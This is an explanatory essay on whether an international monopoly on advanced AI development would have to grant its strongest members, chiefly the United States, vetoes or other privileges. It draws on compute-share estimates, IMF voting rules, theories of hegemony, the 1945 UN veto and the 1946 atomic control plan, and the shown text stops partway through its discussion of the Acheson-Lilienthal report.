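# Must an international AI monopoly give its strongest members special influence?

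## What an international AI monopoly is, and how one member could dominate it

In an international AI monopoly, only one international body may develop artificial intelligence above an agreed level, and its member states forbid such development anywhere else. No such body exists, but several groups of researchers have proposed one since 2023 because they fear that companies and states racing each other will build systems nobody can control.

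A few states, led by the United States with China some way behind, have enough chips, talent and companies to develop advanced AI on their own. These leading AI powers may refuse to give up their own programmes unless they can steer the international one. But if one of them does steer it, the other members will have shut down every competitor to what is in practice that state's national programme.

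### What the plans propose

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) describe the simplest form of an international AI monopoly in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most valuable intellectual work at least as well as a person. Under their proposal, a single, heavily guarded laboratory would have the sole right to train advanced AI models, and every signatory would outlaw such training on its own territory. Hausenloy and colleagues think that letting companies build what they like and having inspectors test the result is too weak, because a system's abilities can grow quickly during training, before any inspector has seen it.

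The ban works by limiting the computing power used to train a model. Training takes an enormous calculation on specialised chips, and a regulator can measure the size of that calculation far more easily than the abilities of the finished model. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations per training run. Cloud companies, which rent out the chips that most AI developers use, already track the size of their customers' jobs and would refuse any above the limit. Member states would also keep a directory of advanced chips and deny chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to any country that stayed out or cheated.

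Little would change below the limit. Hospitals could still use AI to read scans, and banks could still use it to catch fraud. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so the limit would have to come down over time, and somebody would have to decide when and how far.

The laboratory, or joint developer, would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system of 2023, and try to rebuild them in forms that its scientists can prove safe. It would not move on to more capable models until they had succeeded. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its first products to be scientific results, in medicine for instance, which it could share with all members at almost no cost. Later products might be general-purpose systems able to do a large fraction of the economic work that people do now, so control of the laboratory would matter far more than control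 of a shared telescope, for example.

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, arrive at a similar laboratory by a different road. Writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, they sort AI systems into four tiers by risk to global public safety:

- negligible risk, which needs no common international rules;
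- manageable risk, which needs a licence that a national government may issue under common standards;
- tolerable risk, which only an international joint laboratory may take on;
- unacceptable risk, which nobody may take on, the laboratory included, until better safety methods exist.

Here the monopoly covers only one tier of AI systems, so much depends on who classifies them. A member that could get its own companies' systems into the licensed tier would keep them out of the monopoly altogether. The same think tank has continued to work on the idea, and *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) examines the design of the laboratory.

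*A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent human extinction from AI, likewise combines an international laboratory with a ban on its competitors. It aims for a settlement that would last at least twenty years and that states would reach together, on the ground that one imposed by a single side brings its own dangers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, centres on a ban. It would halt dangerous advances, keep today's safe applications available, and let development resume once it could proceed without the risks. A ban without a laboratory gives members less to fight over because it produces no shared AI system, so the dispute over special influence is sharpest when a plan includes a joint developer.

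### Why the ban needs the strongest states

The best current figures on who could break such a ban come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of the world's AI computing power acquired since 2022 had ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including chips made there, and about 18% in all other countries combined. The American lead is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the United States took 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but it relies more on weaker ones.

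These numbers are based on where chips are located, and the split by owner is different. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100 equivalents" had been smuggled into China through 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison). The median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of all the computing power in China. An older split, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, still circulates and matches a count of large chip clusters that Epoch AI made in May 2025.

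On any of these measures, a treaty that left out both countries would mostly bind states that could not build the most advanced systems anyway. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a diplomatic forum on AI safety, says in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that "middle powers" want a say in the rules but lack the computing power for rival models. A treaty without the two countries would also lack a means of enforcement. The MAGIC scheme depends on cloud companies refusing computing jobs and governments withholding chips. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and if Washington stayed out, no other government could reliably order them to refuse jobs.

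It is tempting to conclude that only the United States matters. A little arithmetic argues against that. A thousand H100s, at ordinary efficiency, get through 10²⁴ operations in about a month, and the smuggling estimate implies that China has the equivalent of about two million. So a tenth of the world's supply would be enough for some two thousand forbidden training runs side by side. (The same sum exposes a weakness in the limit of 2023, which plenty of smaller countries could break too. What they could not do is match the largest American or Chinese runs.)

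Hausenloy and colleagues accept the point about membership. They imagine the process starting with national bans in the United States and a small group of other countries that together oversee most advanced development, then growing into a treaty. They explicitly set aside whether those countries would agree.

### Blocking power, directing power and exemption

"Special influence" can mean quite different things, and a concession that is tolerable in one sense may be ruinous in another.

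Blocking power is the ability of one member to stop a decision. An amendment to the charter of the International Monetary Fund, for example, needs 85% of the votes. The United States holds a little over 16%, so it can stop any amendment by itself, although it cannot pass one.

Directing power is the ability of one member to make the organisation act without the consent of the others. A shareholder with 51% of the votes in an ordinary company has it: she can choose the directors while everyone else votes no. In a joint developer, a member with directing power could order a larger training run over the objections of the rest. It could also order the laboratory to deliver the model weights to its own armed forces. (Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system; whoever holds a copy and enough chips can run it.)

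Exemption is freedom from rules, inspections or penalties that bind the other members. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept international inspection of their nuclear material, but places no such obligation on the five states it recognises as nuclear powers. An AI treaty with the same flaw might require inspection of every large data centre in Brazil but none in Texas.

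The power to block decisions can give a member other kinds of power. Suppose that the members of an AI monopoly must vote before they punish a violation, and that one member can veto the vote. That member formally has only blocking power, but in practice it is exempt from punishment because it can veto any penalty against itself. Blocking power can also become directing power when the organisation cannot function without regular approvals, such as an annual budget, because the member can demand concessions in return for its approval. A veto over new training runs alone is much less alarming, because at worst it keeps the laboratory idle, and supporters of these plans already accept delay. The danger of a veto therefore depends on which decisions it covers and what happens when a member uses it.

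### Formal and informal influence

All the examples so far concern formal influence, meaning the votes, vetoes, and reserved seats and posts that a treaty grants. Informal influence comes from what a member brings to the organisation. For example, every president the World Bank has appointed has been a United States citizen, though no Bank rule requires this. A dominant member, one with far more influence than any other, may owe its position to either kind.

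A joint AI developer would give its members unusually good opportunities for informal influence. The familiar source is money, since a member that pays most of the budget can threaten to stop. Chips might matter more than money, because the laboratory would need a great many of them and American companies own most of the world's supply. Staff could also be a source of influence. Hausenloy and colleagues describe a field led by a handful of companies in the United States, and a laboratory that recruited the best people in 2023 or today would recruit heavily from those companies. This could matter even if the employees took no orders from Washington, because they might share assumptions and former colleagues, and want to go home one day to a good job.

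The host country has cruder leverage, because its police guard the gates, its courts can issue warrants, and its grid supplies the electricity. For most international organisations this is a nuisance at worst. The risk is greater for a laboratory whose most valuable product is a file of numbers, because a host that forced its way in could copy the file and keep it. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a neutral site for their laboratory and mention Singapore, partly because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

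Technical knowledge is the least visible of these advantages and perhaps the hardest to correct. Delegates who vote on whether a new system is safe must rely on people who understand it. Secrecy would increase that reliance. To stop leaks, Hausenloy and colleagues would divide the scientists into separate compartments and vet research results before anyone shared them, even with researchers from member states. Most governments would then be voting on systems they knew very little about. A member with its own experts inside the laboratory and its own experience of building such systems would know more, and could often get its way by persuading the others that they had no alternative.

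Voting rights can therefore be a poor guide to who controls the organisation. A treaty might give every member an equal vote and still let one country run it. A treaty might also give a weaker member a veto that it never uses because nobody tells it about decisions in time to block them.

### What a concession must leave intact

Whether a given privilege is acceptable depends on what the monopoly is for. The plans share four purposes, and each of them can fail on its own:

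- The monopoly should end the race. Cass-Beggs and colleagues confine risky systems to a joint laboratory precisely because competing companies and countries cut corners on safety.
- It should stop unsafe development by every member, including the strongest. Their draft obligations would forbid any state to allow an unacceptably dangerous system within its sphere of control, unless the international community had authorised it.
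- It should keep any single state from controlling the result. Cass-Beggs and colleagues list concentrated control of AI as a danger that deserves a protocol of its own.
- It should share the benefits, which might otherwise go to the few people and organisations that own the most productive systems.

Exempting a leading AI power from the ban violates the second purpose almost by definition, since that state is one of the few able to do what the ban forbids. Directing power conflicts with the third purpose. It also threatens the fourth, because one government could decide who gets access to the laboratory's systems and on what terms. Blocking power is harder to judge, for the reasons given above. Yet refusing all concessions can also undermine the four purposes. If a leading AI power stays out, the race continues, the most capable developer remains unbound, and there may be little to share.

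People who accept all four purposes can therefore disagree about special influence. The strongest case for it is that a ban is worthless without the few states able to break it, and those states will not surrender their most valuable technology to a body they cannot steer, so privileges for them are necessary to escape a race that endangers everyone. The case against it is that a monopoly removes every rival that could restrain whoever controls it, so a joint developer that one state can steer would give that state unmatched power with the rest of the world's help, and would be worse than no monopoly.

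## Why strong states ask for control before they join

The case for privileges depends on the claim that a state that can do well alone will bargain for terms it likes before it joins others, and will stay out if it doesn't get them. Political scientists have debated this claim since the 1970s, mostly with evidence from money and trade. Some conclude that a strong state has to lead, and others that it has to restrain itself. At least one concludes that it can leave weaker states without a good alternative.

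### Whether order needs a dominant state

The economist Charles Kindleberger gave an early version of the argument in *The World in Depression* (1973), where he tried to explain why the slump that began in 1929 was so deep and so long. He argued that in a crisis some country has to keep buying foreign goods when nobody else wants them, keep lending abroad, and rescue banks that are running out of cash, even though doing so loses money at the time. Britain had done this before 1914 but could no longer afford to by 1929. The United States could afford to but was unwilling, and each country then protected itself at its neighbours' expense.

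Kindleberger's remedy was for one country to stabilise the world economy. A stable world economy is a public good, meaning that countries benefit from it whether or not they help to maintain it. A small country therefore leaves the work to others, while a very large one may gain so much from stability that it will maintain it alone. Political scientists built this into the theory of hegemonic stability (a hegemon is a state far stronger than the rest). *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) summarises the theory as the view that strong international rules develop more easily when one state holds most of the power.

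The monetary evidence consists of three periods, which Eichengreen describes in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*. Britain dominated the nineteenth-century economy, and the gold standard lasted. The United States dominated after 1945, and the Bretton Woods monetary system lasted until 1971. Between the wars no country dominated, and the system was unstable. The pattern fits the theory, but the periods differ in so many other ways that they cannot prove much.

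Even if the theory is right, it supports privileges less than it seems to. A leader that gains enough from order to provide it alone will do so without extra votes. By Kindleberger's reasoning, a United States that stood to lose enough from an AI race would help end it even on equal terms.

Keohane accepted that a dominant state makes rules easier to create, but he denied that the rules must end when its dominance does. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he argued that institutions spare governments the work of finding partners, striking bargains and enforcing them from scratch each time. Members therefore have a reason to keep useful rules even after the founder has weakened. He did not think such institutions were fair. Stone's *Informal governance in international organizations* (2013) recalls his view that the most powerful states create institutions for their own purposes. Keohane cited OPEC,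 the oil exporters' organisation, as a reminder that cooperation among members can harm everyone else.

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, made another criticism of the idea. He distinguished a benevolent version, in which the hegemon supplies order and everyone gains, from a coercive one, in which it makes the others pay. A coercive hegemon may take more from weak states than order is worth to them. Snidal also argued that a small group of states could supply order without a hegemon. Suppose that policing an AI ban costs 10 a year and is worth 4 a year to each of several large states. None would pay for it alone, but three could split the cost at about 3.3 each and still benefit, even if every other country paid nothing.

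So one state need not dominate. But the United States would still have to belong to the group, since by Epoch AI's figures all other countries together have little more than a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Even if several states shared the burden of leadership, as Snidal argues they can, the United States would keep its bargaining strength because no other member could replace it.

### Restraint by the strong, or no choice for the weak

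Ikenberry, in *After victory* (2001), nearly reverses the claim that strong states need control. He studied what the winners of major wars did with their power in 1815, 1919 and 1945, and after the Cold War. A winner could give orders, but enforcing them takes a lot of resources, and the winner's advantage will not last. Weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them. Ikenberry's solution is a bargain in which the leader accepts institutions that limit what it can do, and the others accept an order that suits the leader and may outlast its supremacy. Roland's (2003) review of the book quotes Ikenberry's description of stable orders as having "low returns to power and high returns to institutions", meaning that a state gets more from working through shared rules than from being strong.

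Ikenberry's argument implies that the leading AI power should offer to limit its own power to attract members. It might open its data centres to inspectors and let foreigners vote on what the joint developer trains. But the leader in his argument does this to secure good terms before its advantage fades, and the American share of new computing power has lately been rising. A government that expects to be stronger in five years has a reason to wait. It might still settle early because it fears the race itself, though that is a different motive from the one Ikenberry describes.

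Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubts that institutions can restrain a hegemon, since a state that needs restraining may be too strong for them to hold. Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After Victory*, considers how his argument holds up against the Iraq War, the rise of China, and what he regards as the Trump administration's radical assault on the US-built order. At the least, these events show that a leading state's restraint can depend on who governs it, so a promise of restraint in an AI treaty would have to survive many elections.

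Gruber's *Ruling the World* offers a bleaker explanation of why weak states join. They may sign because the leader and its partners can go ahead without them, ending the status quo they preferred. Gruber calls this ability "go-it-alone power". One of his cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement. After Canada and the United States opened their markets to each other in 1989, Mexico risked losing sales and investment to Canadian firms with better access. Joining was better for Mexico than staying out, but on Gruber's account its leaders would have preferred the earlier world with no agreement at all, which they could not restore by refusing to sign.

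Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praises this insight about why states join, although he disagrees with Gruber about why institutions have grown in number and strength. The insight alone weakens the case for privilege. If a hundred governments signed an American-led AI treaty, their signatures would show only that they preferred it to being left out while the United States went ahead. Even so, they might all be worse off than before the race began.

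Whether Ikenberry's or Gruber's theory better fits AI probably depends on the country. The United States can go ahead without Brazil or Italy, so it has little need to win them over. It cannot enforce a worldwide ban without China, which has enough chips to break one, so Gruber's mechanism is much weaker in China's case. A generous offer to China and a take-it-or-leave-it offer to almost everyone else would be consistent with both theories.

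### Stone's model: rules for ordinary times, override for emergencies

A leading state can give up most of its formal control and still get its way when it cares most. *Controlling Institutions* (Stone 2011) builds a theory around this possibility to explain how the United States controls the IMF, which lends to governments in financial trouble, with only 17% of the votes.

Stone begins with a state's outside option, which is what it can expect to get if it stays out of an organisation or leaves it. Strong states have good outside options, and they can harm the remaining members by using them. Stone counts this as a form of power, and the threat works best when no state has to carry it out. For a joint AI developer, the American outside option is a national programme, and every other country would bear some of that programme's risk.

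A state with good alternatives to membership has trouble making promises that others believe. Suppose the United States promises to obey every vote. If a vote later threatens something it cares about intensely, it will do better by leaving, and the other members know this in advance. A small member's promise is more credible because it has no better alternative.

Stone describes a trade between the leading state and the other members. In ordinary periods the organisation follows its written rules, which give weaker members a larger share of the votes than their strength would earn them. In return, the others let the leading state bypass those rules when one of its important interests is at stake. It may press the organisation's head in private, for example, or settle the agenda with a few allies beforehand. Stone reports that most major changes of IMF policy appeared first in the G-7, a club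 of seven rich countries.

Overriding the rules must have consequences for the leading state, or it would do so all the time. The usual consequence is bad publicity. But if the consequences are too severe, that state may leave, which would make the organisation less valuable to everyone. The weaker members will stay only while membership, including the occasional override, is better for them than leaving, so frequent overrides give them less reason to take part. Stone defines legitimacy as voluntary participation of this kind.

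Stone sees dangers in giving strong states either too little influence or too much. The United States bypassed the United Nations Security Council over the former Yugoslavia and Iraq when the Council did not support its policies. The IMF followed American preferences so closely that it lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world.

Stone tested the theory using the IMF's archives, interviews with its staff and directors, and a database of its loan conditions. He expected to find American influence mainly in exceptions to the rules, made for important countries in urgent need of money. He found that American interests affected the size, terms and enforcement of loans, and he traced the process through crises in Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Russia and Argentina between 1994 and 2001. This is good evidence about the IMF but weaker evidence about organisations in general, because the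 IMF has a weak board and secretive procedures, which Stone thinks make informal influence easy.

Other researchers have found that a state can have influence without its government giving orders. Chwieroth, whose work Stone summarises, found that countries received larger IMF loans when their top economic officials had trained in English-speaking economics departments, as many of the Fund's own staff had. He also found that countries close to the United States received larger loans. The same could happen in a joint AI developer staffed largely from American companies.

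In her study of the European Union, however, Kleine found that governments often give way to a member facing serious trouble at home, and she found no sign that richer or larger states get more of this deference. Stone replies that she studied routine laws with low stakes, and that German power mattered a great deal in the bailouts of the euro crisis. Decisions about advanced AI would surely be more like the bailouts.

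High stakes also make Stone's bargain harder to sustain. Verdier finds in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance* that informal arrangements can last when members have outside options and only a mild temptation to cheat one another. Stone similarly argues that the World Trade Organization has formal legal procedures for disputes because its members have sharply conflicting interests and none of them would hand over authority that a rival could seize. The IMF's managers can have wide discretion only because the leading financial states seldom disagree about its work. The United States and China disagree a great deal about AI, so a joint developer with a powerful director and vague rules would be a poor candidate for such an informal bargain.

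Better rules can reduce informal influence. In the 1980s, poor countries with a seat on the World Bank's board received more money from its fund for the poorest countries. Morrison, whose work Stone reviews, found that this advantage disappeared after the Bank tied the grants to staff assessments of each country's performance. But the United States and other big donors had used their own informal influence to force the reform through, by linking their contributions to it.

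### The IMF's 85% rule

The IMF's formal rules show that a small privilege can satisfy a very strong member. The Fund weights members' votes mostly by their quotas, the sums they pay in. The IMF's *Annual Report 2025 Appendices* (2025) list 831,394 votes for the United States on 30 April 2025, or 16.49% of the total, compared with 6.14% for Japan and 6.08% for China. Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* still put the American share at 16.49% in 2026.

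Loans and many policy decisions need only a simple majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*, so the United States can neither pass nor block them with its votes alone. Amending the IMF's charter, expelling a member, changing quotas, and allocating more of the IMF's own reserve asset each require an 85% supermajority, so the American veto covers all of these decisions.

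The threshold matters as much as the number of votes. The original charter, printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large, required only four fifths of the votes to change quotas, and with its present share the United States could not block a change under that rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), the United States chose to let its share fall, which made room for new members and reduced its financial commitment, but it protected its veto. This roughly matches what Stone's theory predicts, which is that a strong state will give up formal weight in ordinary decisions but keep protection against the few that could hurt it badly.

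A veto can also do damage when nobody uses it. In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to give emerging economies more weight. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2015) noted that the American share would fall only slightly and that the veto would remain. Even so, the change could not take effect until Congress approved it more than five years later, as Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform* recounts.

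Something similar has happened to a 50% increase in quotas that the members approved in 2023. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ*. The other members cannot reach the required 85% without the United States, which holds 17.42% of quotas. The IMF moved the deadline for consent to May 2026 and then to November. In April 2026, Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* reported that the Fund's head was optimistic that Congress would approve the increase that year. A joint AI developer could face similar delays if one national legislature had to approve its growth.

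China's experience shows that a rising state denied influence in one institution may build another. China produced 17.7% of the world's economic output in 2024, nearly three times its share of IMF votes. It stayed in the IMF but led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2016, where it holds 26.4% of the votes. The Congressional Research Service says that observers widely regard China's frustration with its IMF voting share as one reason. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, warn that many will see the next quota review as illegitimate if it ends in 2028 without changing vote shares. Building a second bank is an acceptable way to protest, but an international AI monopoly would forbid building a second AI laboratory. A frustrated leading power would therefore have to put up with its position or break the treaty.

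### A worked example

Suppose one leading AI power and five weaker states are bargaining over a monopoly, with payoffs invented for illustration. Without a monopoly, the leader gets 60 from its own programme and each of the others gets 10. In a monopoly with equal votes, the leader gets only 45, because it has closed its programme and the others can outvote it. Each of the others gets 25, because the leader has stopped racing and now shares its technology. The total rises from 110 to 170, but the leader would lose 15 by joining, so it stays out.

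Privileges can move some of the gain to the leader. For simplicity, we assume that the five weaker states lose equal amounts and that the leader gains the total.

| Arrangement | Leader gets | Each of the five others gets | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| No monopoly | 60 | 10 | The race continues |
| Equal votes | 45 | 25 | The leader refuses |
| Privileges worth 15 | 60 | 22 | The least the leader could accept |
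| Privileges worth 17 | 62 | 21.6 | Everyone gains by joining |
| Privileges worth 75 | 120 | 10 | The most the others could tolerate |

Any package worth between 15 and 75 to the leader is better for everyone than no monopoly. The leader's outside option sets the lower limit, and the weaker states' outside options set the upper one. A skilful leader could get a package near the top of this range, in which case the weaker states would join freely but gain almost nothing.

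To include Gruber's objection, suppose that each of the five had 20 before the leader started its programme, which reduced this to 10. They would now sign a treaty that gave them 12 each, although this is 8 less than they had at the start. If they could still return to the earlier situation, they would accept privileges worth no more than 25 in total.

### What the leader needs and what it asks for

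The example shows only that equal votes may not be enough to bring in a state with a good outside option, in which case the other members must offer something more. They could offer money or a larger share of the laboratory's income. In the table, a payment of 3 from each of the five would match the leader's outside option without changing the votes.

Narrow blocking power might also be enough. Suppose that, under equal votes, membership is worth 62 to the leader in four years out of five. In the fifth year the others pass something that it cannot bear, perhaps an order to hand over technology with military uses, and membership that year is worth −23. The average is 45. A veto over that one kind of decision would bring the fifth year back to 62, and the average with it. The leader would then join, although it could not order the laboratory to do anything. (The veto in the UN Security Council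 covers much more than this.)

This works only if the leader mainly fears rare disasters. A veto would not satisfy a government that expected sole control of advanced AI to make it permanently dominant. Suppose it valued its own programme at 130. The five others need at least 50 between them, which leaves at most 120 for the leader, so no set of privileges could persuade it to join. A leader that valued its programme at only 40 would join with equal votes and no privileges.

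Much therefore depends on the value of developing AI alone, which nobody can measure. People who propose an AI monopoly tend to think the race could end badly even for the winner, which would make that value low. A government confident of winning safely would put it much higher. It would also have a reason to exaggerate, since a state with a better alternative to joining can get better terms. A demand for control is therefore weak evidence that the leading state would refuse anything less.

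European governments face a small version of this problem when one of them asks for special treatment. Kleine found that they rely on the country holding the rotating presidency to judge whether the request is honest, provided that country has no stake in the matter. An international AI monopoly would probably struggle to find such a neutral judge, because it is hard to think of a country with no stake in advanced AI.

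Exempting the leader is a bad way to get it to join, because it destroys much of the gain. The weaker states get 25 only because the leader has stopped racing. If it could join and keep its own programme, their payoff would fall back towards 10, and they would have promised not to compete with it. Giving the leader power to direct the monopoly carries a similar risk. A leader that could rewrite the terms later would not have to stop at privileges worth 15, or even 75. The upper limit of 75 holds only while the weaker states can leave and still get 10 on their own, and states that have dismantled their AI programmes may no longer be able to do that.

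## The United Nations veto of 1945 and the atomic authority of 1946

In 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union joined a world organisation in which either could veto any serious decision. A year later the United States proposed a second organisation, which would have had a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work and allowed no veto over punishing countries that broke its rules. The Soviet Union would not join. The atomic plan is probably the closest precedent for an international AI monopoly, and the UN Charter shows terms that both governments had already accepted.

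### Why both powers wanted a veto

The League of Nations, which the winners of the First World War founded, gave every member a veto, and at its peak it had 58 members. Its Council and Assembly could settle important matters only if everyone present agreed. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2024) describes how, when China asked the League for help against the Japanese invasion of Manchuria in 1931, Japan vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion and then left the League.

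The League of Nations gave every member a veto, but the United States still did not join. The League's founding treaty obliged members to defend one another's territory, and that promise seemed to apply without a vote, so a member could not veto it. Opponents in the Senate feared that the treaty would take the decision to go to war away from Congress, and it fell well short of the two-thirds majority it needed. James reports that 35 of the 49 Republican senators would have accepted the treaty with a statement that Congress could order a withdrawal, but President Wilson refused to consider this. A veto does little to reassure a state that fears the obligations it takes on by signing. A ban on developing AI would be such an obligation, so a leading AI power might care more about its right to leave than about its votes.

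James finds that the leaders of all the great powers wanted the UN veto, contrary to the common account that Stalin demanded it and the Americans gave in. An American memorandum of December 1943 already listed the option of requiring all four permanent members (France became the fifth later) to agree on decisions about disputes and force. The four governments disagreed about the narrower question of whether a great power could vote on a dispute to which it was a party. The Americans, British and Chinese thought that it should abstain, and the Soviet Union flatly refused to accept this.

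James explains the disagreement partly by how many allies each government expected to have on the Council. The United States and Britain could abstain and still rely on others to protect them. The Soviet Union expected to have no allies there, and Stalin resented that the League had expelled his country over its war with Finland. American leaders also became more sympathetic to the Soviet position as they imagined disputes of their own. In January 1945 President Roosevelt was worrying about what would happen if the Council took up a dispute with Mexico and the United States had no vote.

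Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin reached a compromise at Yalta the following month. A party to a dispute would abstain when the Council recommended a peaceful settlement, but it could vote when the Council considered force.

### What the veto can and cannot do

The compromise became Article 27 of the UN Charter. The United Nations' *Article 27*, an official study of how the Security Council has applied the rule, reprints the original text. The Council then had eleven members, of which five were permanent: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any seven votes could settle a procedural question, such as the time of a meeting. Under the article's third paragraph, every other decision needed seven votes including those of all five permanent members. (Since 1965 the Council has had fifteen members, and the threshold is nine.)

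Suppose that Egypt had complained about British troops on its soil. Britain would have had to abstain from a Council vote to recommend talks, but it could have vetoed sanctions against itself. The Charter's ban on aggression bound Britain as much as Egypt, but the Council could never enforce it against Britain. The veto therefore exempted the permanent members from enforcement, and they could use it to protect their friends as well.

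The veto gave no permanent member the power to direct the Council. A permanent member that wanted sanctions against another country had to persuade the other four, including its main rivals, and at least two elected members. The Soviet Union could stop the Council from acting against it but could not make the Council do anything. Ikenberry counts the settlement of 1945 among his examples of a leader accepting limits on its power, although the Council could limit the United States only with American consent.

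James cites the legal scholar Jennifer Trahan, who blames vetoes, or threats of them, for much of the UN's failure to respond to mass atrocities.

The permanent members can also veto changes to the Charter. Under Article 108, an amendment takes effect only after two thirds of UN members have ratified it, including all five permanent members, so none of them can lose its veto without its own consent. Late in 1946, when Cuba and others were pressing for a review of the veto, the Australian delegation reported that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, opposed any amendment at all. He called the unanimity of the five the backbone of the organisation. A privilege that a state obtains in return for signing can thus long outlast the circumstances that made it necessary. If the members of an AI monopoly expected the balance of AI power to shift, they would have good reason to give such a privilege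 an expiry date.

### The smaller states' challenge

The smaller states tried to narrow the veto at San Francisco, where some fifty delegations met from April to June 1945 to finish the Charter. On 17 May New Zealand asked the great powers to explain which decisions the veto would cover. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable from Australia's delegates to their acting prime minister, reports that only Britain responded. Its delegate gave his personal opinion that the veto would not prevent an investigation. The smaller states then put their questions in writing.

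The small nations waited about two weeks for an answer about the veto because the great powers could not agree on one. Time reported that the United States, Britain, China and France wanted to interpret the veto a little more narrowly, while the Soviet Union insisted on the exact words of the Yalta agreement. Meanwhile, according to the Otago Daily Times' *San Francisco Talks* (1945), at least two great-power delegations were spreading the word that the Soviet Union would not ratify the Charter if the small nations changed the veto.

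The four governments sponsoring the conference finally replied on 7 June, in what the US State Department calls the Four Power Statement. They conceded that no single member could prevent the Council from discussing a dispute. But they kept the veto over investigations, arguing that an investigation might start a chain of events that ended in the use of force. They also argued that the permanent members had the main responsibility for keeping the peace, and that nobody could expect them to act on a decision they had opposed.

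This is a strong argument for a veto over force but a weaker one for a veto over investigations, since a great power that had allowed an inquiry could still block any later step. The sponsors replied that once an inquiry had begun, the Council might be unable to back out without failing in its duties. That would be embarrassing, but less serious than being unable to find out the facts.

The statement also gave each permanent member some control over the extent of its own veto, by letting it veto the decision on whether a disputed question was procedural. In practice, the Council did not always allow this. In July 1946 Canada asked to take part in a discussion of the first report from the UN's Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviet delegate voted no and maintained that the question was not procedural. According to the United Nations study, the president declared the request approved by nine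 votes to one, with one abstention, and invited Canada to the table.

The sponsors called the Yalta formula "essential" if there was to be an organisation. A speaker in the United Nations records for 1946 put it more bluntly, recalling that the other delegations could have a Charter with a veto or no Charter.

Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, still proposed to remove the veto from mediation and conciliation. He called it a glaring defect that one nation could stop the Council from reconciling two others before they came to blows. His amendment lost by twenty votes to ten, with fifteen abstentions and five delegations absent. Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Chifley*, described the result as remarkable evidence of general approval. That was too generous a description of a two-to-one defeat, but he had a point about the abstentions, which included Belgium, Canada and India, all of which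 had declared support for Australia's general position.

Only Colombia and Cuba voted against the veto itself, while other critics abstained, according to a later speech in the United Nations records. In the last week of the conference, the Evening Post's *Small Powers' Views* (1945) reported that the smaller delegations were as unhappy with the veto as ever but promised to accept the Charter loyally.

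These votes show that the smaller states preferred a UN with a veto to no UN, but not how broad a veto the great powers needed, because nobody tested their threat to stay out. The Soviet Union and the American Senate would almost certainly have rejected a Council that could use force against their countries. It is much less clear that either would have stayed out to keep a veto over investigations or conciliation, particularly since four of the five great powers had been ready to compromise.

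### An authority to own the dangerous plants

A few weeks after the conference ended, the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No other country had the weapon, but many of the scientists who had built it expected an arms race. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a UN commission to study the control of atomic energy. In Washington a committee began writing an American proposal under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a government electricity company. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer came up with most of the ideas.

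Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace what became of the proposal and ask what it can teach people who want to govern AI. The consultants rejected a system that relied on inspection, much as MAGIC did almost eighty years later. They proposed that an Atomic Development Authority, under the UN, should own and run everything that could contribute to a bomb. It would take over uranium mines, refineries and the plants that produced bomb material, including the American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge. States would end all their own dangerous work. The Authority would also have its own laboratories and study both military and peaceful uses of atomic energy.

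States could still do civilian research and run power stations under licence. The Authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed nobody could use in a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that no such fuel is technically possible. The division of labour between the Authority and states therefore rested partly on a mistake about which work was safe. An AI monopoly that permitted everything below a certain amount of computation could make a similar mistake.

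### Spreading the plants among countries

International ownership does not stop a host country's soldiers from seizing a plant. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) does not claim that it would, and instead proposes a "strategic balance" in the location of plants and stockpiles, so that no country would have many more on its soil than its rivals.

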